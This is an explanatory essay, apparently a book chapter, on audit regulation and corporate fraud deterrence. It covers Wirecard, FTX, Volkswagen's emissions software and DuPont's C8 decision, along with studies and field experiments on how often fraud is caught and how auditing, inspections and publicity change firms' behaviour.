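Until 2002 American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report around the start of 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress ended this arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

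The act also barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, systems design and several other services to companies they audit. It gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire the auditor, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years. Managers of public companies must now assess their company's internal controls, the routine checks that stop one person from moving money unseen. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

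Congress left companies paying their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat later found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them. Independent directors may care more about accuracy than managers do, but they also tend to suffer when their company's share price collapses.

### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main stock index in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from Asia, where partner companies supposedly handled payments for it. Wirecard told its auditor, EY, that its share of the money was in bank accounts that a trustee held, first in Singapore and then in the Philippines.

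The decisive check was to confirm Wirecard's balances directly with the banks. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY had not done this with the Singapore bank for at least three years, and had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. In June 2020 two Philippine banks said that documents showing Wirecard's balances were false. According to a German court decision published by Omnilex (2024), Wirecard announced on June 22 that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, most likely did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

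EY had been suspicious much earlier. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, it wrote to the company twice in March 2017 about revenue that lacked sufficient proof, and threatened to restrict its opinion. But on April 5 it gave a clean opinion. In 2016 EY had also begun "Project Ring", a special investigation of Wirecard's purchases in India, which ended unfinished in 2018. An accountant who examined the audit for the German parliament's inquiry found "serious failings" and could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts, according to the court ruling in WPK (2026), the magazine of Germany's chamber of auditors.

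The *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in April 2015, and the company collapsed in June 2020. A shareholder association had raised questions as early as 2008. In February 2019 BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters and several short sellers. Many investors took this as a sign that the company was sound. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in 2020, after the collapse.

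In October 2019 the newspaper published internal documents that pointed to invented business, which pushed Wirecard to hire KPMG, another large audit firm, to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the money, which made it much harder for EY to sign off on the accounts again.

Germany's 2021 reform, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, gave BaFin the power to investigate companies' accounts itself. Previously, these investigations had gone first to a private body that could not compel answers. The act also limited an auditor's time with one listed company to ten years and tightened the rules on consulting. It raised the cap on an auditor's liability for simple negligence at such companies from €4 million to €16 million, which is still less than 1% of the money missing at Wirecard, and removed the cap for gross negligence.

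### The claims against EY

The old cap still applies to the Wirecard audits, so the company's insolvency administrator will need to show something worse than carelessness to get the €1.5 billion he wants from EY. In December 2025 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, helped him by ordering EY to open its working files for 2016 onward, including internal notes that a lower court had let it withhold. He sued too late to get the files for 2014 and 2015.

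About 50,000 Wirecard shareholders claimed damages from the insolvent company, but the same court ruled in November 2025 that they rank behind its ordinary creditors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Claims in the insolvency total about €15.4 billion, and the shareholders have little prospect of payment. American investors told a US court that there was no money to recover and dropped their suit, including the claims against EY's German firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025).

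EY is solvent, so it became the main target. Investors tried to include their claims against it in a test case, a German procedure that settles common questions for many plaintiffs at once. In February 2025 a Bavarian court refused because the procedure covered false information given to the market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts along with EY's opinion. The test plaintiff and 1,076 others appealed and lost (Knauth 2026, *Wirecard-Skandal*). Investors can still sue EY for breach of its audit duties.

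In principle the ruling weakens the investors, because each must now litigate against a large firm without the test case, much as individual smokers had to against the tobacco companies. But *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that the investors' lawyers welcomed it, because many individual suits that the courts had suspended to wait for the test case can now resume. The Federal Court of Justice had already held in February 2026 that a lower court should not have suspended a bank's suit against EY, according to another law firm, Glade Michel Wirtz (2026).

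Six years after Wirecard's collapse, EY's only official penalties are a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on taking new audits of listed and other major companies, both from 2023. The criminal trial of the company's former chief executive, Markus Braun, who denies guilt, has taken more than 300 days of hearings since December 2022. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027.

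### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019. Armanino audited its American business, and Prager Metis audited the much larger offshore exchange. Both firms were much smaller than the Big Four, and both gave clean opinions on the 2021 accounts. Both also stated that they had no opinion on internal controls, which is normal for a private company because Sarbanes-Oxley requires that opinion only for public ones. The PCAOB does not inspect private companies' audits.

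FTX's internal controls failed. Many customers who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were sending them to bank accounts belonging to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX's software also let Alameda run a negative balance, which no ordinary customer could do, so it could borrow other customers' deposits without asking. Nobody audited Alameda. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier managed what remained of Enron, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

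An auditor could have found the shortfall by comparing what FTX owed its customers with the assets that FTX itself held. Instead, the news site CoinDesk reported on November 2, 2022, that Alameda's balance sheet showed much of its wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with more than $8 billion of their money missing.

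The response took nine days, but FTX had been misusing deposits for about three years with no clear public warning. Because FTX had no listed shares, it didn't have to publish its accounts, and short sellers had less reason to study them.

The SEC accused Prager Metis of accepting FTX as a client without properly judging whether it had the skill and staff to audit it, and of failing to understand the risk in FTX's ties to Alameda. In 2024 the firm agreed to pay $745,000 to settle the FTX charges and about $1.2 million to settle unrelated charges of breaking independence rules, without admitting wrongdoing. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, received a 25-year prison sentence.

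### What auditors can fairly be blamed for

Auditors answer that the public expects too much of them. They examine samples and work mostly from documents the client supplies. Their professional standards warn that a properly conducted audit can miss a fraud when managers forge papers or conspire with outsiders, and EY did receive false bank confirmations. A search thorough enough to catch every such scheme would cost honest companies a great deal.

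This defense is sound in general but does little to excuse these three audits. Auditors are supposed to get confirmations directly from the bank because a client can forge them. Andersen had the facts about the Raptors, and FTX's dependence on Alameda was a known risk.

A better argument for auditors is that they prevent fraud. A finance director who expects someone to call the bank is less likely to invent a deposit, and auditors often make managers correct figures before anyone outside sees them, though none of this becomes news. Even Wirecard, whose accounts EY could have refused to sign in 2017, shows how powerful a refusal is. The company had survived years of critical newspaper articles, but it collapsed within days of EY's refusal to sign its 2019 accounts.

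### Whether audits improved

One sign of better audits is fewer restatements, in which a company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong. Restatements in the United States peaked in 2006, soon after the new checks on internal controls began, and fell by more than half within a few years. The timing fits the view that the act first exposed old errors and then reduced new ones, although restatements would also fall if auditors stopped looking for errors.

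The PCAOB's inspections measure the work more directly. A firm with more than 100 public clients gets an inspection every year, and smaller firms get one every three years. Inspectors pick a few dozen audits at each large firm, mostly those they consider risky, and record how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates:

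| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, inspectors still found that in a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined, the auditor had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence, as EY had at Wirecard. Such a deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the audit industry's association, rightly adds that because inspectors choose risky audits, deficiency rates may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable from year to year.

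The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the regulator changed at the same time. The House voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The board's chair, Erica Williams, had to leave in July. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

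CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the 2025 figures are implausible. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been 14 to 17%, and the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance are about 1 in 14,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in private, first before the board and then before the SEC. The dates on the Big Four's final reports span two months, with EY's last, whereas all four reports had the same date a year earlier. The article suggests that the board may have removed findings at the firms' request, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

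EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Some of the improvement is probably real, since deficiency rates at all six firms were already falling in 2024 under the stricter board, and Deloitte's rate was only 4% in 2020. Inspectors have also remained strict with some auditors, finding fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But a lenient board would have most reason to favor the Big Four, whose clients make up about 80% of the American stock market's value.

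Outsiders have few ways to check whether audits have improved as much as the inspection reports suggest. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG that, by law, its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. The board published a study explaining the 2024 improvement but none explaining the much larger one in 2025. If the 2025 audits were as good as the inspection reports suggest, few of the audited companies should have to restate their accounts in the next several years.

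## Estimates of how much misconduct is caught and what it costs the firm

Economists have tried to measure two terms in the deterrence condition, the chance of a sanction and its size. Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron let them estimate the chance, because it brought suspicion on hundreds of other companies merely for being Andersen clients.

### The share of frauds that come to light

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treated Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. Andersen's former clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's. Companies with other auditors got less of this scrutiny.

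Suppose that two groups of 1,000 companies each contain 60 frauds. One group is under suspicion, and extra scrutiny finds all 60. In the other group, the usual checks find 20. From those two results alone, a researcher can work out that the usual checks catch one fraud in three, assuming that both groups had the same number of frauds and the extra scrutiny missed none.

The real comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all American and with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They used four definitions, and the counts below follow from the totals and ratios they published:

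| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Implied share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud of any kind, from shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

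They put most weight on the first two rows. A new auditor is well placed to find faulty accounts, but not to uncover a secret price-fixing deal that the company should have disclosed to investors. Their main estimate, which combines those two rows, is that one fraud in three comes to light (95% interval: 24% to 45%).

They then used this share to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. If those are a third of all such frauds, 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. The frauds in these lawsuits are alleged, because companies almost always settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

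The estimate that a third of frauds are caught would be too low if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other firms. If they had committed fraud at one and a half times the usual rate, the usual checks would catch half of all frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other firms on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including scores that predict manipulated accounts, and found none on which Andersen's clients were significantly worse. They repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, after suspicion of Andersen's former clients had faded, and the gap in detected fraud between the two groups largely disappeared.

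The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which biases the estimate in the other direction. If investigators had found only 50 of the 60 frauds in the simple example, the comparison would give the usual checks a catch rate of 40%, when the true rate is a third. So if Andersen's clients were typical, the true share caught is probably below the estimate.

The 10% figure is less reliable than the one-third estimate because it applies a detection rate for faulty accounts to securities fraud of every kind. Using the 47% rate from the lawsuits themselves lowers it to about 7%. The one-third estimate relies partly on the rate for frauds that auditors exposed, which comes from only 21 cases. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises that rate from 29% to 59%, and chance could then explain the gap. The rate for restated accounts stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or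 region is left out. The one-third estimate therefore depends mainly on restatements, some of which may correct honest mistakes.

Other methods give very different answers. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, noted that the number of federal enforcement actions over false accounts from 1978 to 2002 was 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts. If half of those restatements were innocent, the share caught would be 80%. This is probably too high, because it leaves out companies that misreported and never corrected their accounts. Anastasia Zakolyukina (2018) used a model to estimate that only 6% is caught, with a definition of manipulation so broad that it covers 73% of chief executives.

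### Who exposes fraud

An earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever first prompted the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as its whistleblower.

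The company itself revealed the fraud in about 30% of cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 frauds, short sellers 14.5% and stock analysts about 14%. The media and industry regulators (agencies that oversee a particular trade rather than the securities markets) exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Shareholders and the law firms that sue on their behalf exposed only 3% each.

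Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC or a shareholder has to search for it among thousands of companies. Rewards also matter, since a journalist can make a career by exposing a large fraud. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger penalties, the media's share of the frauds exposed rose to 24%.

Employees are also more likely to expose fraud when they can be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The Act often applies in health care, because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample received an average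 of $46.7 million.

Most whistleblowers have no such prospect. Of the employees who blew the whistle and gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by somebody else.

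Auditors' share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Their poor record before then was probably due more to weak incentives than to lack of access. But the study covers only exposed frauds, so it can't show who might have found the rest.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Official tests can miss a violation completely when a company designs its product to recognize them. From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's American diesel cars detected the standard laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was running at speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form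 smog. Testing more cars the same way would not have exposed the company, because they would all have passed.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The group expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

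For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for its diesels' high emissions. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. Deception designed to pass inspection can also survive the kind of extra scrutiny Andersen's clients received, which is another reason to think the usual checks catch less than a third of misconduct.

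### Fines and lost reputation

Fines for false financial reports are usually small. Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 companies that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued for misreporting their finances from 1978 to 2002. Only 231 paid a fine or a civil settlement, and the average legal penalty across all 585 was $23.5 million. Yet the companies lost an average of 38% of their stock market value on the days when news of the misconduct came out.

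About 9 of those 38 percentage points corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Expected fines and lawsuits explain a little over 3 points. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining 25 to lost reputation, meaning the profit that investors expect a company to lose as customers, suppliers and lenders demand better terms or go elsewhere. By this estimate, lost reputation costs a company more than seven and a half times as much as legal penalties do.

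They estimated the lost business by subtracting the other two parts from the total fall, so the estimate includes anything else that investors learned, such as that the managers were incompetent. But they counted losses only on days with an announcement, which leaves out any fall as rumors spread. Even if lost reputation were half their estimate, it would far exceed the fines.

Their figures, combined with the one-in-three chance of being caught, give a rough estimate of whether fraud pays. For every dollar by which a company inflates its value, it loses that dollar if caught, plus about $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. A one-in-three chance of losing about $4.08 is an expected loss of $1.36, so the fraud does not pay. Without the loss of reputation, the expected loss would be only $0.45, and the fraud would pay. The calculation ignores delay and applies the penalties from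 cases that regulators pursued to all frauds.

One large company in ten commits fraud, even though it may be a bad bet for the company. One reason is that managers make the decision while shareholders bear most of the loss. An executive who owns a small part of the company can gain more from a bonus or a well-timed share sale than he loses when the share price falls.

Hidden fraud may also be costly for shareholders. Dyck and colleagues (2023) assumed that a fraud costs a company 25% of its share value if exposed and 10.9% if it stays hidden, since a company may spend heavily on a cover-up. With a third of frauds exposed, the average cost is about 16%. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, that comes to 1.6% of the value of all large companies' shares each year, or $830 billion for the American market in 2021. The 10.9% is the weakest part of this estimate because it comes from the poor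 returns of companies whose accounts looked manipulated, and those shares might have fallen only because they had been overpriced.

Reputational losses are much smaller for pollution than for false accounts. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' share prices fell after news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either. This is probably because false accounts deceive the investors and lenders a company depends on, while pollution mostly harms people who do no business with it. Legal penalties therefore have to be large enough on their own to deter pollution.

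### What DuPont stood to gain by polluting

DuPont used the chemical C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1980s it knew that C8 was toxic to animals, built up in human blood and did not break down. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found C8 in it. Senior managers met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, control its emissions, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

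According to a memo of the meeting, which lawsuits later made public, an incinerator for the waste would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these figures in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to work out whether controlling the emissions would have paid. They calculated that the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in all, in 1984 terms. They put the harm to about 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases and no damage to the environment. The incinerator was therefore clearly worth building for society as a whole.

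For DuPont's shareholders, the incinerator was worth building only if it cost less than the expected penalty. From 1997 to 2017 the company paid or committed about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the return on short-term government debt at the time, this comes to about $100 million. Had DuPont known the size and timing of these payments in advance, the incinerator would have saved it money only if the chance of having to make them was above 19%.

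The penalty was a weak deterrent mostly because it came so late. If the same $1.1 billion had been due immediately, a less than 2% chance of having to pay it would have justified building the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales describe a $1 billion penalty in 2017 as equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but this is true only because more than 40% of the money was due by 2005. A single payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable if the chance of having to pay was below 41%.

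Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance in 1984 must have seemed lower than 19%, because the case against DuPont succeeded only through several lucky events. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers then used settlement money to pay for a health study of about 65,000 people, which led to the evidence linking C8 to disease. If each of these four events had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6%.

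This argument relies too much on hindsight. Any particular route to discovery looks unlikely afterwards, and the calculation leaves out the other ways the truth might have emerged. Some of the four events also did more to raise the amount DuPont paid than the chance that it would pay anything. Better evidence comes from 1991, when EPA offered lower penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. Companies filed 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, which suggests they had been withholding information without much fear of discovery.

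The documents do not show that managers made this calculation. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard, and managers who believed that would have expected few penalties. But people inside the company called C8 its "number one legal issue". In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study C8's effects further, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

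That refusal shows a problem with simply raising penalties. A larger penalty gives a company more reason to avoid learning about a danger and to hide what it knows, so the chance of being caught may fall as the penalty rises. Shapira and Zingales therefore favor measures that reveal information, such as paying whistleblowers in pollution cases, as the government does under the False Claims Act when it is the victim of fraud.

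The people who made the decision faced even less risk than the company. By the time the story drew serious press attention in 2003, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched three decades of news coverage and found no sign of damage to the reputations of the executives involved. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability as a reason for choosing him.

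## Experiments on inspection, auditing and publicity

Case histories can't show whether an inspection made a company clean up, because nobody sees what the same company would have done without it. Comparing inspected companies with others can also mislead, as Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had a serious accident. These have more injuries than other workplaces, which makes inspections look harmful. But injuries usually fall back after a bad spell, so comparing the same workplaces before and after makes inspections look effective.

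Random assignment avoids both problems. If plants are chosen for inspection at random, the inspected and uninspected plants will on average be alike in everything else, including things researchers can't measure, such as the managers' honesty. Any later difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the inspections.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as Enron and Wirecard did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis would have cost about 40,000 for a typical plant. Many auditors therefore probably invented at least some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

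*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

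The engineers also took readings at a sample of these other plants, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the existing system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, and put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. A reading just below the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

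The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them, where someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them, than at the plants that had hired them. So the result can't be due to more honest auditors volunteering for the experiment.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per liter. But plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30.

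The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants probably cut the most because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

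The size of the fall in pollution is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group heavily influence the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues considered those readings genuine, since the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

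The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

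Evidence from China suggests that assigning the checker isn't enough if the party being checked can pay it in some other way. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studied a reform that assigned outside firms to run cities' air-quality monitors. Some cities then signed other contracts with their assigned firm, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. The reform affected such contracts for officials still eligible for promotion, but not for those aged 58 or older.

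### More inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who ran the Gujarat audit experiment, also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. Their trial, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and required the regulator to spread the extra visits among them at random. J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, reports in a summary of the same title that 481 plants got the extra inspections and 479 did not. Each of the 481 was due at least one visit a year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters.

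Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual ones, because the regulator already had some idea which plants these were. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose led to three times as much cleanup as the same number of random ones. They got this figure from a model fitted to the experiment, not by directly comparing two groups of plants.

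The deterrence condition helps to explain the result. Extra visits raise the chance of a sanction, but most plants slightly over the limit faced only a mild one, so doubling that chance added little to the expected penalty. The regulator still had poor information about plants, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random inspections had some benefit in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen firms in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in the article that Levine's testimony summarized, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

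Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher at the inspected firms (95% interval −0.5% to 5.8%), so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of 8%.

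The US Department of Labor's review rates this study's evidence as only "moderate", although Levine called it a randomized trial. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, so the visits probably caused much of the fall.

California's employers had more reason to respond to inspections than Gujarat's plants, because they bear part of the cost of an injury through insurance and lost work. Levine's rough estimate was that one inspection saved an employer and its insurer $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. A plant that discharges dirty water saves nothing by cleaning it unless somebody penalizes the pollution. The comparison groups also had different levels of inspection. California's comparison firms had gone at least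 two years without one before the study matched them, while Gujarat's comparison plants still got the regulator's usual visits.

### Publicity

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces each year, so most employers learn about enforcement only from what happens to others. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions.

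*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it. Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) gave a conservative figure of at least 40, based on workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. The exact number is uncertain, but on either estimate a press release costs much less than the inspections needed to match it.

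Press releases could work by making managers expect more inspections, or by giving workers a reason to quit or demand safer conditions. In the draft, workplaces improved only where unions were strong, which supports the second explanation. The American Economic Association warns in an article that the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect.

### Pollution on unwatched days

Monitoring can also change behavior only while measurements are being taken. To save money, the EPA lets many air-quality monitors run one day in six, and it publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. A six-day cycle rotates the monitored day through the week, so the comparison does not simply reflect quieter weekends.

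Particle pollution around these sites was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when pollution had been well below. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. Where a monitor shut down permanently, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days it used to run, while pollution on the other days changed little. Polluters had apparently been emitting less on monitored days without emitting more on the others.

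Local governments probably helped arrange this. The EPA judges whole counties against the air-quality standards, and a county that fails can lose federal highway money and face stricter rules for its factories. On days when the monitors were running, cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. No single factory has the same reason to time its emissions, but gaps were larger in areas with many wood-product makers, which often have spare capacity and can shift production more easily.

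Measuring more often seems to help. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Running a monitor daily cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for running it every sixth day.

Some local governments may also switch off monitors when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors went offline when the same governments had issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors did not show it, but a regulator that relied on the remaining readings in those 14 areas would underestimate the pollution.

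### Combining the studies

Each of these studies covers one kind of rule in one place. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) looked for a general answer with a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. They took 80 effect sizes, or measures of how much offending changed, from 58 studies and sorted them into four groups: laws, punishments, regulatory policy such as inspections, and several approaches used together.

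Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently, on both companies and individuals. Punishment may still be able to deter, despite its weak result. In an earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) noted that corporate offenders run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Under the deterrence condition, such punishments should have little effect.

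The 2014 review also gives reason to doubt the later result for companies. It found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals but no significant effect on companies. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to report that a measure worked, so experiments such as the one on Gujarat's auditors deserve more weight than the average of all the studies.

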